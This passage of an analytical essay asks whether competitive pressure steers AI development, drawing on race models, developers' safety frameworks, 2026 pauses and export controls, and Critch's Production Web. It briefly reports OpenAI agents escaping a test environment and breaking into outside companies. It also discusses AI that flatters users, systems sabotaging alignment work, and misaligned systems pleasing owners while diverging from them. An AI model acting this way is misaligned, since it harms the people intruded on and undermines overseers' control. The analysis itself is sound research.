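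If the prize is large and close, the cost of precautions hardly matters. Let each of two safe teams that meet earn 1 per round on average. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and takes it sooner, so it averages 2s(1 − p) and leaves the safe team with nothing. Two unsafe teams average s(1 − p) each. When a share x of the population is unsafe, safe teams therefore earn 1 − x and unsafe teams earn s(1 − p)(2 − x). For unsafe teams that are one and a half times as fast:

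| Chance of disaster | Unsafe teams spread if their share is above | Earnings if all teams are unsafe (all safe = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.35 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.15 |

When p is 60 per cent, unsafe development takes over from almost any starting point, even though every team ends up poorer. People who worry about a race have this case in mind. When p is 80 or 90 per cent, there are two target sets, and where the population starts determines which one it reaches. Safety has the larger basin once p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent here.

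Teams have more reason to be cautious when the prize is distant. Suppose the prize is so far off that only each round's ordinary income matters, that two teams split this income in proportion to their speed, and that precautions cost almost nothing. Safe teams then take over at any risk above 20 per cent, whatever the initial mix of safe and unsafe teams, because they still get a share of the income even though they are slower.

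At 10 per cent, the unsafe teams do better even as a group, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) finds that punishing all unsafe conduct can therefore lower welfare in a short race. This finding deserves little weight for advanced AI, because a disaster in this model harms only the team that causes it, while the disasters people fear from AI would also harm everyone else.

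*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in a similar race. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The maximum risk affected people's choices, as did early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. The paper's evolutionary model includes teams that act safely or unsafely depending on what their opponent does. If real developers behave this way, a credible sign that a rival has slowed down could matter a good deal.

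Both models also take the payoffs as given. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the usual assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that the racer shares the added risk, that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. On this view, developers race partly because they misjudge the payoffs, and correcting that mistake could end the race without a change in the rules.

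### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that specifies which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Successive versions of these frameworks are the best documentation of the conditions under which each company says it would stop.

In the first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic expected to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, the company's adoption of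 its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Within about six months, all three companies had tied their commitments to what rivals do, as the claim predicts. But these clauses are permissions that a company may never use. Other parts of the frameworks became stricter. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities in September 2025. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent in July.

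The frameworks had spread from one company to the next, starting with Anthropic in September 2023, then OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The clauses about rivals appeared in a similar way, with Anthropic again the first of the three. Developers evidently watch each other and can copy exceptions to precautions as well as the precautions themselves.

Testing time fell at first. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests. Extending this trend would have given the wrong prediction for 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to a select group of users. The public later got Fable, a version with the same underlying capabilities and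 more safeguards.

### Nineteen days without two models

The US Commerce Department then took a step that looks like a perturbation. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to Mythos or Fable. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile users would get around the safeguards. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

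Bove describes the result as a return to the status quo. The department withdrew its own order, so the return does not show whether the race would recover from such a disturbance by itself. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* links the decision to added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

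Competition may have influenced how the standoff ended. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in a close contest with OpenAI to list first. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with those plans, which gave Anthropic a reason to cooperate. It agreed to give federal authorities its future models before release so that they could look for weaknesses. OpenAI was not free to exploit the gap either, since the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported. The lasting effect of the episode was therefore a change in the rules towards more testing.

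For a real test, the order would have had to stay in force for Anthropic alone. Researchers could then have watched whether rivals hurried to win its customers, and whether they relaxed their precautions while doing so.

### Asking for a slower race

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

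The statement did not change any company's schedule, so it created no disturbance for the race to overcome. It is a request for a rule change. It is also good evidence of what insiders believe, but people can be wrong about how much freedom they have to act differently, and those who would rather not stop may find it convenient to believe that their rivals force them to continue.

OpenAI had just paused some of its own training. In July its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Early tests then suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both events as reasons for the stronger safeguards. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI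 training run over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on the market. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that so many people were using it that OpenAI had to stop new sign-ups for its $200 plan. This case comes closer to a test than the June order, because OpenAI both began and ended the interruption. But the dates don't show whether the safeguards were ready after a few weeks or the pressure to release was too strong to wait for them. Telling these apart would require knowing what standard of readiness OpenAI had set beforehand. The episode does show that a company's own framework can slow it down during a race.

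Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic took only the first on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second needs the cooperation of the rest of the industry, and the third needs that of other governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that the industry should not be left to police itself.

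At the end of November, Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical staff moved from building capabilities to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it to help improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much competition limits a company that slows down alone, although Amodei also calls the 14 days an experiment and a first step.

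Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and needed the time for later stages of training anyway. One reply is that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a public pretence. Another commenter points out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work.

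Even if the delay is entirely real, it fits the race model, in which Armstrong's leader can be as careful as its lead allows. Amodei also compares the six weeks with the size of companies' leads. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause by a company without a lead would be much stronger evidence against the claim. As of early December 2026, the delay is still running, so it is too early to say whether rivals will use it to catch up, or whether Anthropic will then shorten its tests to make up the time.

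### Racing to be safer

Amodei thinks that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits who had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits did this, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. This specific mechanism relies on the same rivalry that is supposed to erode safety, but the only evidence for it here is the account of an executive whose company benefits from the story. Investors at least did not react badly to caution. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though many things can affect a share price on a single morning.

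Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which pushes other developers to move faster too. Amodei concedes this tension. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the higher standards don't justify a faster race.

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. Will Hunt's 2020 study *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* looked for a race to the bottom in aviation and found that the industry was adopting AI slowly and cautiously. Aircraft makers compete hard, but a regulator has to certify their products, and a crash scares passengers away from the whole industry. In the terms of Armstrong's model, an aircraft maker gains little by cutting corners. Even so, Boeing rushed the 737 MAX's development to compete with a new Airbus, and two of the planes crashed within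 five months, killing 346 people. AI developers had no such regulator when their race began, and the government review that started in June 2026 is at most a first step toward one.

### Too few companies

One history of three companies is too little evidence to settle the question. If each company had been as likely to loosen its framework as to tighten it, and had decided independently, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of all three loosening theirs. Their decisions were not independent, because each had read the others' frameworks. The interruptions of 2026 also came close together. In six months the developers went through a government order, a serious security incident, sudden gains in capability and preparations to sell shares, and any of these could explain a change in caution. The companies chose when most of the pauses began and ended.

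Model releases offer a better test than companies because there are many more of them. If developers had to report when each model finished training, how many days they tested it and which problems they left unfixed at release, researchers could compare models released just after a rival released something better with models the same developer released in quieter months. If testing was regularly shorter in the first group, and stayed shorter after a change of chief executive, that would be evidence of steering. A few dozen releases might be enough to detect a difference of even a week or two.

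## An economy automated under competitive pressure

Many more companies buy AI than build it, and they compete over how much work they hand to it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this competition could lead to human extinction without any person or machine aiming for it. The mechanism is a robust agent-agnostic process, one whose result does not depend on who carries out its steps.

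Critch's illustration is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler tries to catch up. The people at the front choose the route, but anyone can end up at the front. Critch adds that the easier way to keep one person from going is sometimes to talk the whole group out of it. The group is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, and a highly retargetable one, since everyone would go elsewhere if they heard that the restaurant had closed. But the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, whereas nobody wants the outcome in Critch's main story.

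### The Production Web

In the first version of that story, competing technology companies sell software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they form a self-sufficient network. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

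Critch then changes who does what:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that software takes over first | Managers' | Engineers' | Managers' |
| Banks | Too slow, so companies switch to digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the companies' business |
| Governments | Lose track of what the companies do | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but strict countries relax their rules or fall behind |
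| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

Critch reasons that a robust process probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which favours fast producers over slower ones, such as humans. Managers and engineers can lose their jobs in either order, as long as both eventually do. For this loop to work, a firm that automates too little has to earn less than its rivals, and the lower earnings have to make it automate, shrink or close. The same mechanisms moved the bakers' opening times towards four o'clock.

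Critch declines to call the process an agent, because the label would confuse more than it would help. Critch only advises looking for control loops beyond the usual people, companies and AI systems. Some of these loops may be useful. For example, Critch supports a proposal for market-like competition to supply regulation, which could keep pace with technology better than governments do.

### Three stories with one author

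Critch names the outcome in advance, but it has three parts: the economy moves towards more automation, then less human control, and finally human extinction. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the other two, since a fully automated economy could still serve people. The story also lacks a baseline. A firm without rivals would also automate some of its work to save money, so only automation beyond that amount is an effect of competition.

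The three versions also cover very little of the possible basin. All begin in a market economy where firms may buy any software they like. None begins with a state monopoly, with worker-owned firms, or in a country whose voters have banned automated management.

The variants of the Production Web that change who automates first illustrate what robustness would mean. They do not show that a real economy is robust, or that repeated runs would end alike, because Critch wrote every ending. In the similar experiment that gave trained pricing programs new partners, the researchers could not choose the result, and prices fell. Version 1c comes closest to a checkable claim because it describes a correction, in which countries that regulate strictly either relax their rules or lose importance.

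The process climbs a ranking based on speed and volume of production. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may dislike automation. The manufacturing data support this objection, since business hardly moved towards the more productive firms within a decade. AI might give its users a larger and more lasting advantage, as small steel mills had over the integrated works, but the story assumes this will happen.

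### What an aligned firm would do

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem. A firm whose AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what its owners want, would automate too. It would join the same trading network, produce about as efficiently as any other firm, and have profits to spend on its shareholders, who need food and air. The story therefore needs a point where the firm acts against its owners, and Christiano could not find one. If oxygen were running short, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it as other systems work to build factories. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought that the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

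Critch answered with a story about company boards. At first, an automated chief executive checks its plans with the board at regular meetings. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even though the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. In this story, each company's own board makes the decision that harms its owners, under pressure from other boards.

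Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners content at each step, while moving further from what they want, is a standard example of misalignment. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. That part of the dispute is about how to use the word "alignment", but they also disagree about how much a firm loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano considers an owner who reinvests 95 per cent of income when the average is 99 per cent. He estimates that this owner's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The share actually falls by only 31 per cent, because the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900.

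The same calculation shows when Critch would be right. If meetings with the board cut a company's growth rate by a tenth, its wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^0.9, or about 4,000, and its share falls by 60 per cent. If they halve its growth rate, its wealth grows only 100-fold and it keeps one per cent of its original share. A one-time delay, for instance to make the system reliable before giving it control, reduces the company's share but does not keep shrinking it. Critch's answer therefore depends on oversight continuing to slow growth substantially, which the board story assumes.

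Carl Shulman argued that even boards that cannot agree among themselves are subject to governments. A few large powers control most of the AI industry, he argued, and they have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than the prospect of extinction. If these governments had honest AI advisers, they would know what was coming and could force a slowdown. Critch was less confident, and in the same discussion estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures race each other to extinction in this way this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system.

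### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers and depend on their consent. This need is easy to overlook because institutions have always had it. When AI replaces human labour and thought, the need declines and the explicit controls weaken too. For example, people without wages have less to spend, and strikes lose their force when nobody needs the strikers' work. Weaker control in one area then weakens it in others, as when companies use their wealth to influence the law.

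Rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil, give a partial preview. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

An invented example shows how the target moves. Suppose that a state spends e on each citizen's health and schooling, and collects 2h√e in taxes on that citizen's work, where h measures how much the economy needs human labour. The state's surplus per citizen is

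2h√e − e,

which is largest when e = h². When h is 10, the best course is to spend 100, which brings in 200 and leaves 100. If AI reduces h to 5, the best spending falls to 25. A state that still spends 100 now collects only 100 and has nothing left over, while a rival that spends 25 collects 50 and keeps half of it for roads or weapons.

At any given h, a state that wants the largest surplus, or fears rivals with larger ones, has a reason to return to e = h² whenever it departs from that level. The fall in h is a rule change that moves this target from 100 towards zero. Because the movement has a direction, it is not drift. Each cut is a reasonable adjustment to a slightly smaller h, so no official has to decide to abandon the citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on firms and states, and expect countries that hold back from automation to fall behind those that do not.

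The pull towards spending less on citizens may be weak, however. Suppose h has reached zero and every state collects 1,000 per citizen in taxes on machines. A state that spends 100 on each citizen keeps 900, so a state that spends nothing has 11 per cent more to compete with. If machine taxes rise to 100,000 per citizen and spending stays at 100, the difference is only 0.1 per cent. Generosity then hardly puts a state at a disadvantage, and how citizens live depends on what the people in charge want. The disadvantage would remain if citizens expected to share in the growth, since spending would then rise along with the machine taxes.

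This is close to the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that if AI is aligned, some humans will keep control. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent. Culture would still depend on human taste as long as humans had money to spend on it. If the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies have truthful AI advisers, it is unclear why they would compete until they lost control themselves. The post's guess is that a future in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

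The objection is convincing against the claim that everybody loses power. It offers much less reassurance for people without capital, who would depend on the goodwill of a small group. The argument would therefore be easier to defend if its conclusion were that most people would have little influence, regardless of who holds the rest.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long enough for gradual disempowerment to happen. It argues that developers will assign large numbers of AI systems to improve alignment. Systems that are aligned well enough will make progress, and their successors will make more, while the rest will make little progress and some may sabotage the work and seek power. Slight misalignment would then lie on the boundary between two basins of attraction, and a small push in either direction would end it.

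The same post outlines a version of the threat that it calls more convincing than expected. In this scenario, around 20 frontier companies compete, and their customers increasingly choose AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger. People come to see nothing wrong with AI systems using resources for their own purposes. Those who disagree deploy less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

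Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that in gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and sometimes reversed course, and even the expectation of advanced AI can set off such conflicts. The future may therefore branch at many points. Jedlička uses history to suggest possibilities and does not measure how strong resistance would be. Resistance inside one country would also not be enough if its competitors kept automating, as in version 1c. But the objection identifies a real omission, because an account that leaves out opposing forces cannot show that the process would overcome them.

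### Models with one outcome and models with two

Formal models at least make their assumptions visible. One of the simplest, in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), defines human economic power as the share of all labour income, human and AI, that goes to humans. This share falls to zero as AI labour grows, but the model assumes that human wages decline exponentially, and its measure of power excludes what people earn from capital.

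Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, examine how competition affects the amount of automation. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff reduces demand for its whole sector. It keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales. Let s be the saving from automating one job, ℓ the spending that the sector loses as a result, N the number of firms and k the rate at which each further job becomes harder to automate. As long as the result lies between 0 and 1, each firm earns most by automating a share

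α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

of its jobs, whereas the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose that a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, so s is 70. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and other work or transfers replace 30 per cent of a lost wage, so ℓ is 35. These proportions are the paper's own illustration, and setting k at 100 completes the example:

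| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Gain in profit per job, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

The row for a single firm provides the baseline that the Production Web lacks. With five firms, cheap AI accounts for 35 of the 63 percentage points of automation, and rivalry for the other 28. A firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so firms that know their own interest go straight to 63 per cent from any starting point, and any firm that strays from that level returns to it. A tax of 28 on each automated job would move the target back to 35 per cent. The revenue could pay for retraining, and if displaced workers then recovered more of their lost income, the tax needed would shrink over time. Within the model, then, competition steers the economy towards only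 partial automation, and hurts the firms' owners as well as their workers.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) makes a different assumption about costs and finds two stable outcomes. All firms in its model already use AI, and each decides whether to keep a full team of specialists working with it. A team costs the same however much the firm sells, but it lets the firm keep more of each dollar of sales. Teams therefore pay off only when the local market is large, and the market is larger when other firms keep their teams, because their employees spend part of their wages locally.

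In a simplified example, a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales and pays 30 in wages, while an automated firm keeps 70 cents and pays 10. Each firm gets 90 in sales from customers outside the area and other sources, and workers spend half their wages on local services.

| | Market per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | 105 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
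| All other firms automate | 95 | 55.5 | 56.5 |

In either outcome, no firm gains by changing its choice alone, although everyone earns more when all teams stay. Keeping a team and automating are equally profitable when the market is 100, which happens when half the firms have teams. If firms look only at current sales, an area recovers all its teams if it starts with more than half of them and loses them all if it starts with fewer. Forward-looking firms can reach either outcome from the same starting point, depending on whether they expect the market to grow or shrink. If outside sales are 80 per firm instead of 90, the market never exceeds 95, so every firm automates whatever the others do.

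Banerjee and Wang conclude that when two outcomes are possible, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams can restore the better one, which then sustains itself. Whether competitive pressure resembles Critch's control loop therefore depends on how capable AI is, how large the market is, and how much of the market comes from wages. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms reach the same target from any starting point, while in *The Reverse Big Push*, where they end up can depend on the path they took.

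*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models human supervision of AI and finds that it is also unstable. Firms automate a task once they can measure its results well enough, which removes the junior jobs where people learn to be expert supervisors. Better tools for checking AI's work and better simulated training for people could slow or reverse this loss, so collapse is not inevitable.

### Firms that hold back

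The evidence most relevant to Critch's claim would come from firms or countries that automate less than their competitors. If a control loop is at work, they should lose business, then automate, and then stop losing business. The last two steps matter because a firm might lose business for other reasons, and automating might not stop the losses.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list recent cases of automation. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and AI was cited as a main cause in over half of the cases. In February 2026 Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

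None of these cases includes a competitor that kept its staff, lost customers and then cut jobs too. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Even if Dorsey's prediction comes true by February 2027, it would be hard to tell whether competition caused the cuts, because a monopolist with the same cheap AI would also cut jobs.

One experiment gives a small reason to doubt that competition always forces people to delegate. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a repeated pricing game could hand their decisions to an algorithm. Some kept control when delegating meant committing fully to whatever the algorithm chose. The algorithm can sustain high prices when it plays against itself, but it made the market more competitive when it played against people. The experiment does not show that a firm could keep control for years and stay competitive,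 but it does show that adoption is a separate step that needs its own evidence.

A better study would compare firms that were alike in 2024 but automated at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as the date a union contract expired. For countries, researchers could check whether strict rules on automation drive away investment, and whether governments relax the rules after losing it. Studying firms that rehire would help to distinguish the model of layoffs with a single target from the model with two. If a city paid its law offices and design studios to rebuild their teams for two years, and the firms dismissed those teams when the payments stopped, the result would favour the single-target model. If firms kept their teams wherever most neighbouring firms had also rebuilt theirs, the result would favour the model with two targets.

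## What the answer changes for AI risk

How strongly competition pushes AI development towards particular outcomes affects what anyone can do about the risks from AI. It may push strongly towards a harmful outcome, strongly towards a good one, or so weakly that much of what happens depends on chance.

| | What one can predict | What care by one company achieves | What new rules achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
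| Strong pull towards harm | Where the industry ends up, but perhaps not when | A delay | A better outcome, if they change what pays |
| Strong pull towards a good outcome | Where the industry ends up, but perhaps not when | Little, though the industry also recovers from one company's recklessness | Possible harm, if they weaken the pull |
| Weak pull, much chance | A range of outcomes with rough odds | A lasting change in the odds | A pull where there was none |

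Prices in Smith's double auctions tended strongly towards a good outcome, but they did not settle there when only sellers could name them. If the market for AI worked like this, the main danger would be a badly designed rule. In Arthur's market for two technologies, by contrast, chance decided which one took the early lead, and giving away a few copies at the start was enough to change the odds.

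The answer may also differ between variables. For example, competition could push every developer towards shorter tests, while which safeguards become standard depends on chance. A forecaster could then predict how long developers will test their models but not which dangers they will test for.

### What one company can do

People who think competition is robust often conclude that acting on a single company is futile. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar assumption, that changing one agent often leaves the risk about the same. The conclusion is right about a single perturbation that leaves the industry inside its basin of attraction, but only in the long run.

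Suppose that competition keeps the average testing time for a new model at 20 days, and that the industry closes half of any gap from that figure each month. A company campaigns for caution and raises the average to 28 days. Over the next three months the average falls to 24, 22 and 21 days, and after half a year the gain is almost gone. But if the company repeats the campaign every month and adds 8 days each time, the average soon rises to about 36 days after each campaign and falls to about 28 before the next. Sustained effort can therefore keep testing times higher despite strong competitive pressure, but only while the campaigns continue.

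The robustness of competition does not imply that it resists rule changes. If large customers start demanding a test that takes 40 days, the industry's resting point moves to 40 days. The pull toward that point then protects the company's gains instead of erasing them, so a well-chosen rule achieves more when the pull is stronger. A single company can help bring about such a change by persuading customers or lawmakers, or by publishing a method that makes long tests cheap.

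A large company may also be able to push the industry out of its basin. In the model where teams copy each other, if the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, unsafe methods spread only when more than 57 per cent of teams use them. If 60 per cent of the field is unsafe and a developer that makes up a tenth of the field switches to safe methods, the unsafe share drops to 50 per cent and safe methods spread to the rest.

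Even without any rivalry over safety itself, a safety effort can make less difference if the market would have done the same work later. In a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers who worried about safety developed it, but AI assistants would be poor products without something similar. Dafoe suggested that if those researchers had done nothing, companies might have solved the problem about two years later.

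Dafoe still favours heavy investment in safety, but recommends looking for safety work that the market would not produce in time. Detecting deception by very advanced systems may be an example. If weaker models don't deceive in the same way, companies can sell them without solving the problem, and may first encounter it in a system that is already dangerous.

### When rivalry decides how a technology develops

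Scholars of technology have long disagreed about how much choice people have over its development. Technological determinists think that technology follows its own path and reshapes society. Constructivists reply that people choose between competing designs, and they cite detailed histories of those choices. In 2015 Dafoe proposed military–economic adaptationism, an explanation that allows for both views.

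A society can ignore a new technology until a rival becomes richer or stronger by using it. After that, the society has to adopt the technology or lose resources to the rival. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." On this account, people have the most freedom over short periods, when rivals are far away, and in matters that hardly affect wealth or military strength.

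Dafoe noticed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. Both can be right about what they study, because a force that is hard to see at a small scale can still matter at a large one. The Moon causes tides in the sea, for example, even though someone watching wind and stones make waves in a pond would see no sign of its pull.

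The main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In Dafoe's account, the government brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had largely lost the skill. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commander Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn all it could about Western industry, and within decades it was a major military power.

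Japan departed from what military competition favoured and returned to it once it came under military pressure, much as a perturbed market returns to its target. But Dafoe was looking for a society that had gone against that pressure, and he says that most cases are less clear. Estimating how often societies return would require a list of all those that gave up a useful technology, including any that suffered no harm as a result.

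Dafoe also cites how quickly the German and Japanese economies recovered after the Second World War. This is weaker evidence about competition. After a war destroys factories and roads, each new one adds more to output than usual, so an economy can recover quickly even if it has no rivals.

To work, a rule on AI has to cover everyone who can put pressure on those who obey it. Japan's policy on guns worked while it covered everyone who could threaten the shogun, and failed when a threat came from someone it didn't cover. A national AI law can protect a careful developer from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. How long a country can hold out alone depends on how soon others can use their advantage against it. Japan held out for two centuries because the sea protected it, but an AI company's customers can leave in an afternoon. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined, but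 adds that governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary.

### Drift and losses that nobody can undo

Even if competition turned out to pull AI development only weakly towards any particular outcome, that development could still be dangerous. A process with no tendency towards disaster can reach one by chance, and the damage may be permanent.

Imagine a safety margin that starts at 10 and goes up or down by one at each step. If it reaches zero, something happens that nobody can reverse, such as the release of an AI system that copies itself faster than people can delete it. The table shows how likely this is for three kinds of walk:

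| Steps that lead towards zero | Zero within 100 steps | Zero within 1,000 steps | Zero eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| 50% | 32% | 75% | 100% |
| 55% | 67% | over 99% | 100% |

In the middle row, the walk is fair, so a margin of 10 is equally likely to reach 20 or zero first. From 20 it is equally likely to reach 40 or zero first, and so on. The chance of doubling k times before reaching zero is 1/2ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the walk is certain to reach zero eventually. If 55 per cent of steps lead away from zero, the chance that a margin of 10 ever reaches zero is (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13 per cent. If 55 per cent lead towards zero, the margin shrinks by an average of 0.1 per step, so reaching zero from 10 takes 100 steps on average.

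Read literally, Flint's definition even covers the fair walk, because the walk ends at zero from any starting margin and after any push that leaves the margin positive. But each step is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, and the walk is certain to end at zero only because it can't leave zero once it gets there.

It is also hard to tell in time whether a walk is fair or slightly biased towards zero. In 100 steps, a fair walk takes about 50 towards zero and a slightly biased one takes about 55, but both counts typically vary by about 5. The biased walk will probably have ended before there are enough steps to detect the bias.

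A larger margin mostly delays reaching zero. If a company's caution doubles the margin from 10 to 20, a fair walk's chance of reaching zero within 100 steps falls from 32 to about 5 per cent, but the walk still reaches zero eventually. The delay may be enough if the dangerous period is short, for instance because better defences arrive. If a rule makes 55 per cent of steps lead away from zero, the chance of ever reaching zero falls from certainty to 13 per cent with the original margin, and to below 2 per cent with the doubled one.

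### Whether competition favours selfish AI

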